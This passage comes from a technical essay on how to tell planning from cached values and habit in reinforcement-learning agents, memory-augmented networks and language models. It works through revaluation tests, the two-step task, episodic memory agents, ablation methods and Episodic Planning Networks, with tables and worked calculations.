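| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 did about as well after route changes as after reward changes, whereas an agent using only a successor representation should do worse after route changes. I don't put much weight on this result because the scores varied widely and depended strongly on the room layout. The models are also from 2023, so their scores are poor evidence about what current models can do.

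Another weakness of the small layouts, which Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prompt already describes every complete route, so the model only has to alter one step of a route it has just read. In larger layouts, the prompt gave only the connections between neighbouring rooms. The models could list these connections correctly, but when they had to use them, they invented doors, took unnecessarily long routes or went round in circles. When asked to find the shortest path to a room in a neighbouring cluster, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at the others. Its context contained all the necessary facts, so storage did not cause these failures.

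The two revaluation prompts also have the same correct answer, room 1. The best choice before either change is room 2, so a model that always switches when it reads about a change would pass both tests. Raising the value of the chest in room 5 to only 20 dollars would catch such a model, because room 2 would still be the better choice.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents that is closer to the animal version. Two identical copies of an agent would learn from rewards which response to give to each cue, one through brief training and the other through long training. The researchers would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that it no longer has value, and would test them without feedback. If only the copy with long training kept giving the response that had earned that outcome,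 this would suggest a habit strengthened by repetition. If both copies did, and had learned little about which response earned which outcome, this would suggest weak goal-directed control.

They haven't run this experiment. Their paper audits 43 published studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them, and checks one earlier study of anxiety in GPT-4. In that check, language models from other developers correctly predicted that a person's anxiety score would rise after a traumatic story and fall after a relaxation text. GPT-4's scores could therefore have come from its knowledge of how people respond.

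A devaluation test has the same weakness, because psychology texts describe how habits persist after long training. As a control, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a "told copy", which reads a description of the training in its context but doesn't go through the training itself. If this copy shows the same habit, the researchers can't attribute the habit to the training. The control works only if the copy can use such a description in some other task.

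### When a planner looks habitual

An agent with a built-in planner can still fail a revaluation test. Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier work in which three deep-learning agents with learned models (PlaNet, Dreamer v2 and MuZero) failed to adapt their plans when rewards changed. An external memory adds more ways to fail, since the agent has to write the new fact, deal with the old one and retrieve the right entry before planning can help.

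If the agent walks through the emptied room X but doesn't record the change, it will still go left, expecting a reward of 10, even if it plans. Researchers can check for this by reading the agent's memory, if it is text, or by giving the agent a choice that requires no planning, such as one between the doors of X and Y. The human experiment included a similar check, in which participants said during the second phase which middle picture they preferred. Researchers can also add the missing entry themselves. If the agent then goes right, it had failed because it didn't write the change to memory.

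The memory may also keep the old fact along with the new one. Suppose it contains three entries of 10 for room X and one of 0, and the planner averages them. Its estimate is 30/4 = 7.5, so the agent goes left. The memory would need five entries of 0 to bring the average down to 3.75, below the 4 in room Y. Deleting the old entries before the test removes this problem. If the agent then goes right, the old entries caused its earlier choice.

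*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents replace old information when they don't have to plan. Its Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors. At the start of each, the agent sees a cue for left or right, which it must remember until the next junction. Each new cue cancels the last. With one corridor, the agent only has to keep the cue in memory, but with several it also has to replace the old cue with the new one.

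They compared an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with trainable gates that control what it forgets, with GTrXL, a transformer that caches its past activations. They also tested two designs that they class as structured external memories, FFM, in which old traces fade at set rates, and SHM, which learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. An agent succeeded only if it completed the whole maze. With corridors of random length up to 10 steps, the mean success rates over ten training runs were:

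| Agent | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| FFM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SHM | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The drop is too large to be explained by longer mazes giving an agent more chances to make a mistake. If SHM had a 0.91 chance of success in each corridor, independently of the others, it would complete three about 75 per cent of the time, but it did so only 6 per cent of the time. FFM fell from 100 per cent to zero, although it completed all the three-corridor mazes when every corridor was exactly 10 steps long. Its ability to replace a cue seems to have depended on predictable timing.

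These scores can make the failures look more complete than they were. In mazes with three or five corridors, SHM and GTrXL typically got through all but one corridor, so they must have followed some of the new cues. Shchendrigin and colleagues also trained the agents separately on each type of maze, and a low score could be due to a problem in training as much as a limit of the memory. In a harder task with three coloured cubes that changed position, every agent scored zero, which is little help in explaining why any of them failed.

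The maze results are still a good reason to test whether a memory can replace facts before using it in a revaluation test. An agent with an excellent planner and a memory like FFM could still go left at the junction because the memory hadn't replaced "X holds 10" with "X holds 0". A test of retention alone wouldn't detect this failure, since FFM scored 1.00 with a single cue.

Even when the memory contains the right fact, retrieval may return an older entry that resembles the current situation more closely. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent in a grid world can miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. Researchers should log what the agent retrieves at the junction and judge its choice by that information. If retrieval returns only "X holds 10", a planner would also go left, so the trial can't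 separate planning from habit.

Researchers can then repeat the trial with the correct entry added to the retrieved text and the old one removed. The agent may respond to the added sentence only because it is new or comes last, so another copy of the agent should receive an equally prominent but irrelevant sentence. If an agent still goes left after retrieving the correct entry, cached values become a more plausible explanation, though the agent may also be bad at planning or rely on an old map in its weights. Assigning new rewards and routes in every training episode would make reliance on an old map less likely.

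The way an agent updates its cached values can also be misleading. With a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary Q-learning agent that finds X empty twice lowers its value for left from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, so it switches after the second trip. The episodic controller of Blundell and colleagues keeps choosing left however often it finds the room empty, because its stored values never decrease. A few extra trials with feedback after the main test can distinguish this fault from an ordinary habit.

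### When a cached-value agent looks like a planner

Replay can cause the opposite mistake by letting an agent revise its cached values before the test. In the swapped-routes example, suppose the learning rate is 1. The agent has walked from the left corridor into Y and from the right corridor into X, so it values the left corridor at 4 and the right corridor at 10. If it replays its two stored transitions from the junction to the corridors, its value for going left falls from 10 to 4 and its value for going right rises from 4 to 10. It then goes right at the junction, which would be taken as evidence of planning.

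A language-model agent can do something similar in its notes. After finding X empty, it may write "X is empty, so turn right at the junction from now on" and later just follow the note.

Testing immediately after the change leaves less time for replay, but some agents replay after every step, even while observing the change. It is safer to let the agent record new transitions but block updates to its stored values. Similarly, an agent with written notes can be allowed to record raw observations, such as "the left corridor leads to Y", but no advice about what to do. The agent still has all the information it needs to plan at the junction, but an agent that depends on revised values or advice will go left.

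Researchers can also copy the agent just after it observes the change and give the copies different amounts of time before the choice. If the copies switch only after a pause, they probably revised something during it, and comparing their stored values and notes from before and after the pause would show what. A single choice without feedback is best, as it was in the castle experiment, because an agent that replays between test trials could fail the first trial and pass the second.

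## The two-step task and its memory version

The two-step task gives a researcher hundreds of informative choices, compared with one for each change in a revaluation test, because the rewards keep changing while the subject keeps choosing. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues used it to separate planning from cached values in people. Researchers have since given versions of the task to neural networks, including one with an external memory.

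The task resembles the junction with two rooms, except that each direction can lead to either room. Going left leads to room X on 70 per cent of trials and to room Y on the other 30 per cent, and these percentages are reversed for going right. The more frequent result of each choice is called a common transition and the other a rare transition. In each room the subject chooses between two further options, and each of the four options gives a reward with its own probability. These reward probabilities drift independently between 0.25 and 0.75, so the subject has to keep learning about rewards, but the transition probabilities never change.

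The original experiment used Tibetan characters and coloured screens instead of doors and rooms. Seventeen people played 201 trials each. They knew that the transition probabilities were fixed and that each first option led mainly to one second-stage state, but they had to learn which one.

### A reward after a rare transition

Suppose an agent goes left, ends up in room Y through a rare transition, and finds a reward there. An agent with cached values raises its value for going left, because going left came before the reward, and becomes more likely to go left again. A planner raises its value for room Y. Going right leads to Y more reliably, so the planner becomes more likely to go right.

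To keep the sums small, give each room a single option, start every value at 0.5 and set the learning rate to 0.4. A reward of 1 then raises the value of Y to 0.7, and the planner calculates:

Left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

Right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

The agent with cached values now has a value of 0.7 for left and 0.5 for right. The two methods agree after a common transition. For example, if going left had led to X and a reward, both would favour left.

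People don't always take the option with the higher value, so models of the task turn values into probabilities:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(left) − Q(right)]))

The larger β is, the more consistently the agent picks the better option. With β at 5, the agent's chances of going left again are:

| Last trial | Cached values | Planning | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
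| Common transition, no reward | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

The mixture gives planning a weight of 0.39, a figure that comes from the human data below.

An agent with a successor representation would also match the planning column. Its row for going left has 0.7 under X and 0.3 under Y, and multiplying these by the rooms' current values and adding the results gives the same 0.56. With fixed transitions, the two-step task changes only the rewards, so it never includes the route changes that would distinguish a successor representation from planning.

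### Stay probabilities and the weighted model

The stay probability is the chance that the subject repeats its first-stage choice from the last trial. Researchers usually fit a logistic regression to predict whether the subject stays, with the last trial's reward, its transition type, and the interaction between the two as predictors. Acting from cached values produces an effect of reward alone, while planning produces an interaction because a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward.

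Daw and colleagues found that both the effect of reward (p < 10⁻⁸) and the interaction (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵) were significant. Of the 17 people, 14 showed a reliable effect of reward, 10 showed a reliable interaction, and 7 showed both.

They also fitted a model that calculates values in both ways and combines them:

Q = wQ_MB + (1 − w)Q_MF

Here Q_MB is the value from planning and Q_MF is the cached value. The weight *w* ranges from 0 (pure model-free control) to 1 (pure planning), and its median was 0.39. At that weight, left in the example above is worth 0.39 × 0.56 + 0.61 × 0.7, or about 0.65, and right is worth about 0.55. The person would probably go left again, but less reliably than someone who used only cached values.

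The weight describes how much each set of values influences choices, assuming the person calculates both sets and nothing else. It isn't the share of trials on which the person plans.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed in simulations that planning does not improve performance in this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) found the same in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, where their planner earned a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and their agent with cached values on 55.8 per cent, against 50 per cent for random choices. Planning helps so little because the transitions are too unreliable and the options too similar. An agent trained only to earn reward would therefore have little reason to learn to plan, so experiments with artificial agents tend to use more reliable transitions and a larger gap between good and bad rooms.

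### A recurrent network with a planner's pattern

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained an LSTM on such a version. They set the common transition at 75 per cent. One room gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and they chose the better room at random at the start of each episode.

The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, and a model-free method adjusted its weights over many episodes. Because the good room differed from one episode to the next, the network couldn't succeed by always favouring one door. It had to learn to adjust its choices within an episode, using only its activations. This is meta-learning, in which slow training produces a faster learning procedure inside the network.

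The trained network's stay probabilities showed the interaction expected of a planner and no sign of the simple reward effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, so its choices depended on recent rewards.

By the standard interpretation, a model-free training method had produced model-based control. But Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the same pattern, and they suspected their network worked that way. They had kept the transition probabilities the same in every episode, which would make such a solution easy to learn.

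### Adding an external memory

Wang's network loses what it has learned when an episode ends. The episodic LSTM of Ritter and colleagues avoids this by storing its working memory, which in an LSTM is called the cell state, and restoring it later. The key for each stored state is a cue such as a string of ten binary digits. At every step the agent retrieves the state whose key best matches the current cue, and the network updates its cell state as follows:

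c_t = i_t ∘ c_in + f_t ∘ c_(t−1) + r_t ∘ c_ep

The symbol ∘ means that the vectors multiply entry by entry. The first term brings in the current input and the second carries over the previous cell state, as in any LSTM. The third adds the retrieved state, c_ep. The reinstatement gate r_t has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, and the network computes it from its current input and previous output:

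r_t = σ(W_xr x_t + W_hr h_(t−1) + b_r)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights W_xr and W_hr and the constant b_r. If an entry in the retrieved state is 2 and its gate is 0.4, the network adds 0.8 to its working memory.

Adding the retrieved state directly works because old and current cell states use the same format. When Ritter and colleagues fed the retrieved vector in as an extra input instead, performance fell to chance. They thought the many noisy new inputs made it hard for the network to learn to use its previous action and reward.

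One experiment gave good evidence that the agent used its store. The agent chose among ten options, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. A handwritten character, drawn differently every time, identified each task. With the network's weights frozen, the agent lost less reward each time a character came back. The same network without the store showed no such improvement.

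Their episodic two-step task was meant to show how the agent turned a memory into a choice, which the previous experiment doesn't show. One room again pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and before each trial there is a 10 per cent chance that the rooms swap probabilities. The agent also sees a cue in the second stage of every trial. In the second half of each block of 100 trials, it sees an old cue before its first choice. If it then reaches the same room as it did on the cue's original trial, it receives the same reward as on that trial. If it reaches the other room, the reward depends on that room's current probability.

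### Four strategies

Ritter and colleagues considered four strategies, which differ in the trial they use and in whether they account for the transition. The two incremental strategies use the last trial, and the two episodic ones use the trial the cue points to. In each pair, the model-free strategy repeats a rewarded action, while the model-based strategy works out which room is worth reaching and takes the action that usually leads there.

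Suppose that on the last trial the agent went left, reached Y through a rare transition and got nothing. The cue points to an older trial, on which it also went left and reached Y, but found a reward:

| Strategy | Trial it uses | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental model-free | Last | Left earned nothing | Right |
| Incremental model-based | Last | Y is poor, and left usually leads to X | Left |
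| Episodic model-free | Cued | Left earned a reward | Left |
| Episodic model-based | Cued | Y will pay, and right usually leads to Y | Right |

The episodic model-based choice is best here because reaching Y is certain to bring a reward, while X gives one at most 90 per cent of the time. If Y had given no reward on the remembered trial, going for X would be better, since X gives a reward at least 10 per cent of the time and Y would give none. An agent with perfect recall would therefore ignore the last trial whenever it had a cue.

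Ritter and colleagues tested which of the four strategies the trained agent used by fitting a model that predicted each first choice from a weighted sum of the values under each strategy. On trials without a cue, the agent used both incremental strategies. On cued trials, it also used the episodic model-based strategy, so the last trial still influenced it when it should not have. Ritter and colleagues note that a 2017 study by Vikbladh and colleagues found the same combination in people.

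The agent also earned more reward than the same network without the store, which supports the claim that it used the cues. It is less clear how information from the last trial reached the next choice. They say that they generally reset the network's state after every episode in their experiments, and they call each trial of this task an episode. A complete reset would leave nothing in working memory for an incremental strategy to use, so the network presumably kept its state between trials here.

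The gates are weaker evidence. They opened more when the cued half of a block began, and they were most open when the agent made its choice. On cued trials, the average gate value was 0.365 when the agent chose correctly and 0.358 when it chose wrongly (p < 10⁻²⁰). At those averages, an entry of 2 in the retrieved state would add 0.730 on correct trials and 0.716 on wrong ones.

The p-value is tiny mostly because there is so much data. Ritter and colleagues averaged the gate's time course over 500 blocks containing 25,000 cued trials. They acknowledge that the difference is very small and that other processes may control how the agent uses its memory. Averaging could also hide larger differences in a few entries of the gate.

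### Imitating a planner with a learned response

Akam and colleagues describe two agents that show the planner's pattern without predicting where an action leads. Both rely on the fact that going right is rewarded more often than going left when Y is the good room. An agent can learn this from its rewards alone, just as it could learn to go right when a light comes on.

The simpler agent uses the end of the last trial as its light. It keeps separate cached values for left and right after each of four events, and ordinary trial and error teaches it these responses:

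| End of last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in X | Left |
| No reward in X | Right |
| Reward in Y | Right |
| No reward in Y | Left |

If the agent goes left, reaches Y through a rare transition and finds a reward, it follows the third row and goes right on the next trial. If it reaches X instead and finds a reward, it follows the first row and goes left again. The agent therefore stays after a rewarded common transition and switches after a rewarded rare one, even though it has no model of which door leads where.

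The second agent keeps an estimate of which room is currently good, and has learned a response for each possibility. The estimate is an inference about a hidden state of the world, so Akam and colleagues call this the latent-state agent. The agent doesn't predict the outcomes of its actions, because the step from "Y is good" to "go right" is a stored response.

With the rewards used by Ritter and colleagues, the agent would work as follows. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that Y is good. A reward in Y is nine times as likely if Y is good (0.9 against 0.1), so by Bayes' rule the estimate becomes

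p ← 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)]

After no reward in Y, 0.1 and 0.9 change places. The agent then allows for a possible swap before the next trial:

p ← 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

Starting from an even chance, three visits to Y might go like this:

| Visit to Y | Estimate after the outcome | After allowing for a swap | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.90 | 0.82 | Right |
| Reward | 0.98 | 0.88 | Right |
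| No reward | 0.45 | 0.46 | Left |

A single failure changed the agent's choice, and with these numbers it always will. Because of the possible swap, the agent can never start a trial more than 90 per cent sure (odds of 9 to 1), and each outcome shifts the odds by a factor of nine. Even ideal inference therefore amounts to following the last trial, and the best choices on uncued trials are the ones in the four-row table. The incremental model-based strategy also uses only the last trial and leads to the same four choices, so a fit to the agent's choices couldn't distinguish it from ideal inference, however many trials there were.

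The same shortcut works with a cue. The agent only has to apply the four responses to the trial it retrieves, so "reward in Y" leads to "go right". It might even have converted one into the other before storing the cell state, in which case the memory contains only a preference for going right.

This shortcut works only if each door's usual destination stays the same throughout training. If going right usually leads to Y, for example, the network can store the response in its weights. Wang and colleagues say they held the transitions constant, so the shortcut could explain their result. Ritter and colleagues do not say in *Been There, Done That* whether they did the same, and refer readers to a companion paper for details. Without that information, "episodic model-based" is best read as describing which past events affect the choice and in which direction. The agent has clearly combined the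 remembered room with the remembered reward, but it may not have predicted where either door would lead.

### What better analysis can detect

The ordinary stay-probability analysis can go wrong even with an agent that has no such shortcut. Akam and colleagues simulated a reduced version of the task with one option in each room, common transitions on 80 per cent of trials, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped between blocks. The planning agent earned rewards on 64.9 per cent of trials and the agent with cached values on 59.4 per cent, but in this version both showed the interaction expected of a planner.

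The cause is the agent's preference before the trial. When its values strongly favour one door, that door is usually the correct one. A planner tends to stay after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one. After a correct choice, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a total of 80 per cent. After a wrong choice, the total is only 20 per cent. The agent also stays more often after these two kinds of trial, but only because it already had a strong preference.

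Adding a predictor for whether the last choice was correct removed the false interaction (p = 0.67), while the real planner still showed a clear one. When the rewards drifted, the predictor also had to reflect how much better one room was than the other. This correction doesn't detect agents that use shortcuts, because the transition and the reward do affect their next choices.

Looking at earlier trials helps distinguish one of these agents from a planner. In the reduced task, the agent with the four-row table chose based only on the last trial, whereas a planner's values also reflected earlier trials, whose influence gradually decreased with age. Earlier trials had a similarly fading influence on the latent-state agent, and with well-chosen settings it earned about as much as the planner.

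Akam and colleagues could still separate the latent-state agent from the planner by fitting both models to the simulated choices, because each set of choices was most likely under the model that had produced it. But if the comparison omits the latent-state model, the planner fits that agent's choices better than either standard form of cached values does. Ritter and colleagues fitted four strategies, none of them latent-state, so their analysis would probably have classed such an agent as model-based.

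### Changing which door leads where

The most direct remedy is to change the transitions. Suppose the doors swap, so that going right usually leads to X instead of Y. An agent that has learned "reward in Y, so go right" will keep going right and usually miss the reward, while a planner that has observed the swap will go left.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a version in which the transitions switch and an extra input indicates which of the two settings is active. The agent has to learn what the input means. This input was meant to make planning and cached values produce their classical patterns again. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also uses such cued reversals.

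This rules out the fixed four-row table, but an agent could learn a table with eight rows, four for each setting. More variety would make such a table less practical. With six doors that usually lead to six different rooms, there are 720 arrangements, and a researcher can keep some of them out of training. If the agent chooses well in a new arrangement after observing where each door leads, it can't be using a stored response to that arrangement. It could still be using a successor representation it has just learned, and ruling that out would require a task with a longer route and a further change after learning.

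For an agent with an external memory, the best time to swap the doors is between storage and recall. The agent first finds a reward in Y and stores the trial. After the swap, it enters each door several times without reward and sees that the doors have switched. Then the old cue appears. If the agent plans from its memory when it chooses, it will go left to reach Y. If the memory contains only a preference for going right, the agent will go right. The agent also has to show that it has learned about the swap, for example by going to whichever room the researcher names. No one appears to have run this test on the episodic LSTM.

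### The dispute over human data

Many researchers have concluded from the same analyses that people use planning and cached values together. Feher da Silva and Hare disputed that interpretation in 2020. If a pure planner can produce an effect of reward, a weight between 0 and 1 doesn't prove that people use cached values.

One simulation by Akam and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their planner revised its estimate of the transition probabilities after every trial. When it revised the estimate slowly, it looked like an ordinary planner, but when it revised quickly, the interaction between reward and transition shrank and became smaller than their simple effects.

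In the earlier example, someone goes left, reaches Y through a rare transition and finds a reward, so the value of Y rises to 0.7. Suppose this person overreacts and concludes that left now leads to Y 90 per cent of the time, while still believing that right leads there 70 per cent of the time. Left is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68 and right is worth 0.64. The person goes left again, as an agent with cached values would, but does so by planning with a mistaken model.

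Daw and colleagues told their participants that the transitions were fixed, which should have made this mistake less common. But the participants still had to work out which option led where, and they may not have fully used what they were told.

Researchers still interpret the weight as a mixture. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports an average weight of 0.63 and significant effects of reward and of the interaction. Its researchers also simulated choices from the weighted model and estimated the weights again, and the new estimates correlated with the original weights at 0.82. This shows that the method can measure the weight if people do combine two sets of values, but it can't show whether they do, because every simulated person was designed to combine them.

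### Language models that predict human choices

Researchers have used the task in a similar way on language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded from GPT-3's choices that the model took a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) used the same method, with 20 rounds per game, to score language models on their "model-basedness". Akam's two agents would also score well on such a measure. As with a devaluation test, descriptions of the experiment may also have been in a model's training data.

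Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. They presented it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition. In the two-step task, it simulates model-free, model-based and mixed players in roughly the proportions found among humans. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that such a match is no evidence of a human-like mechanism. LAPITHS is their framework for assessing claims about human-like mechanisms.

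Five other language models, with access to a searchable file about the task, each predicted 300 human decisions. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better and random guessing between two options scores 0.693. The last column converts each score into the typical probability that the system gave to the person's actual choice.

| System | Score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
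| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 with the file | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Weighted model of planning and cached values | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, outcomes removed | 0.669 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1, outcomes removed | 0.688 | 0.50 |

The last two rows matter most. The file listed the current trial's outcomes, including where each first choice would lead and which second choices would be rewarded. People in the experiment never had this information. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current outcomes, the two models they retested did little better than guessing.

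This shows that a system can predict people's choices using information they didn't have, and so by a different process from theirs, but it is poor evidence that ordinary language models can match Centaur under the same conditions. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated probabilities by sampling each model's answer 150 times, whereas Centaur's score came directly from its token probabilities, and they warn against a strict comparison.

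The good scores don't show that these models lacked a planning mechanism, either. A file that lists where each choice leads and the reward there is a map memory, and a model could plan by combining the two entries. The model could also have picked up a simpler pattern in the file.

Da Pelo and colleagues' test of brain data has a similar weakness. They asked language models to produce activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the results correlated with human recordings at up to 0.93. But the instructions included an example of such a pattern, and the models may have largely copied it. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and use the result to argue that a high correlation across regions is easy to obtain.

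Da Pelo and colleagues go further when they score Centaur on the mechanisms that the task is supposed to require. They give it zero for model-based evaluation because it produces each choice in a single pass through the network and has no explicit table of transitions. But the Sokoban network had no explicit planner either, and Bush and colleagues found plans in its activations. Da Pelo and colleagues did not look for a comparable computation inside Centaur.

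## Removing memory and planning components

Researchers can also use ablation, which means removing or disabling part of an agent or its memory, to see which choices change. It makes sense to check that an agent uses a memory at all before using ablation to find out how. Agents sometimes keep information in places that nobody designed as a memory.

### An agent that remembered by where it stood

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) put two agents in a T-shaped maze. A tile at the start of a wide corridor was grass if the reward was at the left end of the maze and sand if it was at the right. The agents could see only one tile around them, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to turn. One agent had an LSTM. The other had no internal memory, so its actions depended only on what it could see at that moment.

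In half of the 2,000 runs, the researchers let the agent walk down the corridor undisturbed. In the other half, they pushed it to the opposite wall just before the turn. The table gives the probability of reaching the correct end.

| | With LSTM | No internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
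| Sand, pushed to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The second agent had learned to move to the wall on the correct side and later turn towards whichever wall it was next to, using its position as external memory.

Observation alone couldn't have shown this, because the agent with the LSTM also walked along the correct wall at least 98 per cent of the time. In ordinary runs, the cue, the wall and the final turn nearly always matched, so an agent that remembered the cue would look the same as one that followed the wall.

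The second agent nearly always went to the wrong end, as it would have done after the other cue, so the push had replaced one usable record with another. A confused agent would have reached the correct end about half the time.

### Episodic Planning Networks

An agent that uses its memory may still only be looking up what worked before, without planning. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, by Ritter and colleagues, tests what a planner adds by comparing Episodic Planning Networks (EPNs) with agents that had no planner.

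Earlier agents with episodic memory retrieved entries, added them together with different weights and passed the sum through a small network. Ritter and colleagues suspected that this was too little computation for planning. An EPN keeps the entries separate. Each one combines the previous observation, the action and the current observation. Before every move, the agent attaches its current goal to each entry and then updates all the entries several times with the same rule:

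B_(i+1) = f(B_i + φ(B_i))

B_0 is the memory with the goal attached. The function φ normalises the entries and applies attention between all of them, and *f* is a small network that processes each entry separately. The agent adds its current location only after the last round. Another network then processes each entry, the agent keeps the largest value of each feature across the entries, and a policy network turns the result into an action.

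Suppose the goal is room X in the building with the hall. After one round, the entry for turning left at the junction could record that this move ends at the goal. After two rounds, the entry for going east from the hall could record that the goal is two steps away. The design allows this but doesn't require it, since training rewards the agent only for reaching goals.

Ritter and colleagues tested the agents on two tasks. The Memory and Planning Game is a four-by-four grid of symbols, redrawn for each episode. The agent sees the symbol at its location and the symbol it has to reach, but not where either lies in the grid. It gets a new goal each time it collects one, and has 100 steps to collect as many as possible. Because the goal keeps changing, a record of which moves led to a goal earlier helps little. The earlier agents did about as well as an ideal explorer that forgets everything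 whenever it reaches a goal. The EPN was taking the shortest routes after only a few goals.

One-Shot StreetLearn replaces the symbols with Google Street View photographs. The agent sees its current view and a picture of the goal, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. Each episode lasts 200 steps and takes place in a new neighbourhood with five intersections.

| Agent | Goals per episode | Steps per goal |
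|---|---|---|
| EPN | 28.7 | 7.0 |
| Episodic memory, no planner | At most 14.5 | At least 13.8 |
| LSTM | 10.0 | 20.0 |

An episodic memory without a planner added at most 4.5 goals to the LSTM's score, while the EPN scored at least 14.2 more than that. In the last third of each episode, when it had explored most of the neighbourhood, the EPN scored 88 per cent as much as an oracle that knew the whole map.

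These results come from each agent's best run in a large search over training settings, so they don't show how reliably each design learns. The test area was also less foreign than it sounds, because it was the south-east of Paris and the training areas included the rest of the city.

Agents trained with more rounds of attention did better. In neighbourhoods of the size used in training, two rounds were nearly enough. In neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections, which the agents had never seen in training, four rounds had a larger advantage over two. One would expect this if each round extends the plan further from the goal. With four rounds, performance relative to the oracle fell only slightly in the larger neighbourhoods.

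Ritter and colleagues then examined what the planner computed in each round. They froze a trained agent's weights, replaced its policy network with a decoder, and trained the decoder to estimate the distance from any location to any goal. They trained six of these decoders, one for each number of planning rounds from one to six. Each extra round made longer distances easier to decode, even beyond the four rounds the agent had used in training. In one neighbourhood with 12 intersections, the area where the decoder worked well spread outwards from the goal as rounds were added.

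Before each move, the EPN uses stored transitions to compute every location's distance for its current goal, and it doesn't write these distances to its memory. They resemble a table of cached values but are closer to the values computed during sweeps of value iteration. If a researcher edited a transition, the agent would compute new distances on its next move, whereas a cached value would stay the same until something corrected it.

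### Training without a component or disabling it later

Ritter and colleagues describe the agents without a planner as ablations of the EPN, but trained each one separately. The comparison shows that the planner helps an agent learn to solve these tasks, but not how much a trained EPN relies on its planner for a particular move. To measure that, a researcher would have to disable the planner in the trained agent, for example by cutting its four rounds of attention to one.

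The two methods can give very different answers, as experiments on MuZero show. MuZero is a game-playing program that searches with a learned model and also has a network that proposes moves directly. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the researchers trained one network on Ms. Pac-Man with 50 simulations per search, then tested it with other numbers of simulations and with no search at all. Search improved the agent's play throughout training, so the trained agent relied on it to some extent.

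*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that in most environments search helped more during training than after it. During training, search gave the network better targets and more informative experience to learn from. After training, it helped strongly only in Acrobot and Go on a 9 by 9 board. In the other environments, disabling search in a trained agent could suggest that planning hardly mattered, while training an agent without search could suggest that planning was essential. Both conclusions could be right, because an agent can plan during training and store the results in its weights.

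### What each kind of removal destroys

Several methods can remove a memory's contents, but they don't all destroy the same information. Suppose the memory at the junction contains "left 10, right 4".

| Method | Memory afterwards | What survives | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Left 0, right 0 | Keys and number of entries | The values and their usual size |
| Averaging | Left 7, right 7 | The average value | Differences between entries |
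| Shuffling | Left 4, right 10 | Every key and every value | Which value belongs to which key |
| Swapping in another building's memory | Left 3, right 8 | A complete, consistent memory | The match with this building |

In a memory of rewards, zeroing an entry gives the agent a false memory that the door earned nothing, rather than removing its memory of the door. If a researcher zeroes only the entry for left, the agent will go right for the reward of 4.

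To remove an entry completely from an attention-based memory, the researcher has to mask it so that its weight is 0. Zeroing its key still leaves it with a positive weight, because attention takes the exponential of each entry's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, two entries with scores of 2 and 0 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Zeroing the first entry's key lowers its score to 0, and both entries then have a weight of 0.5.

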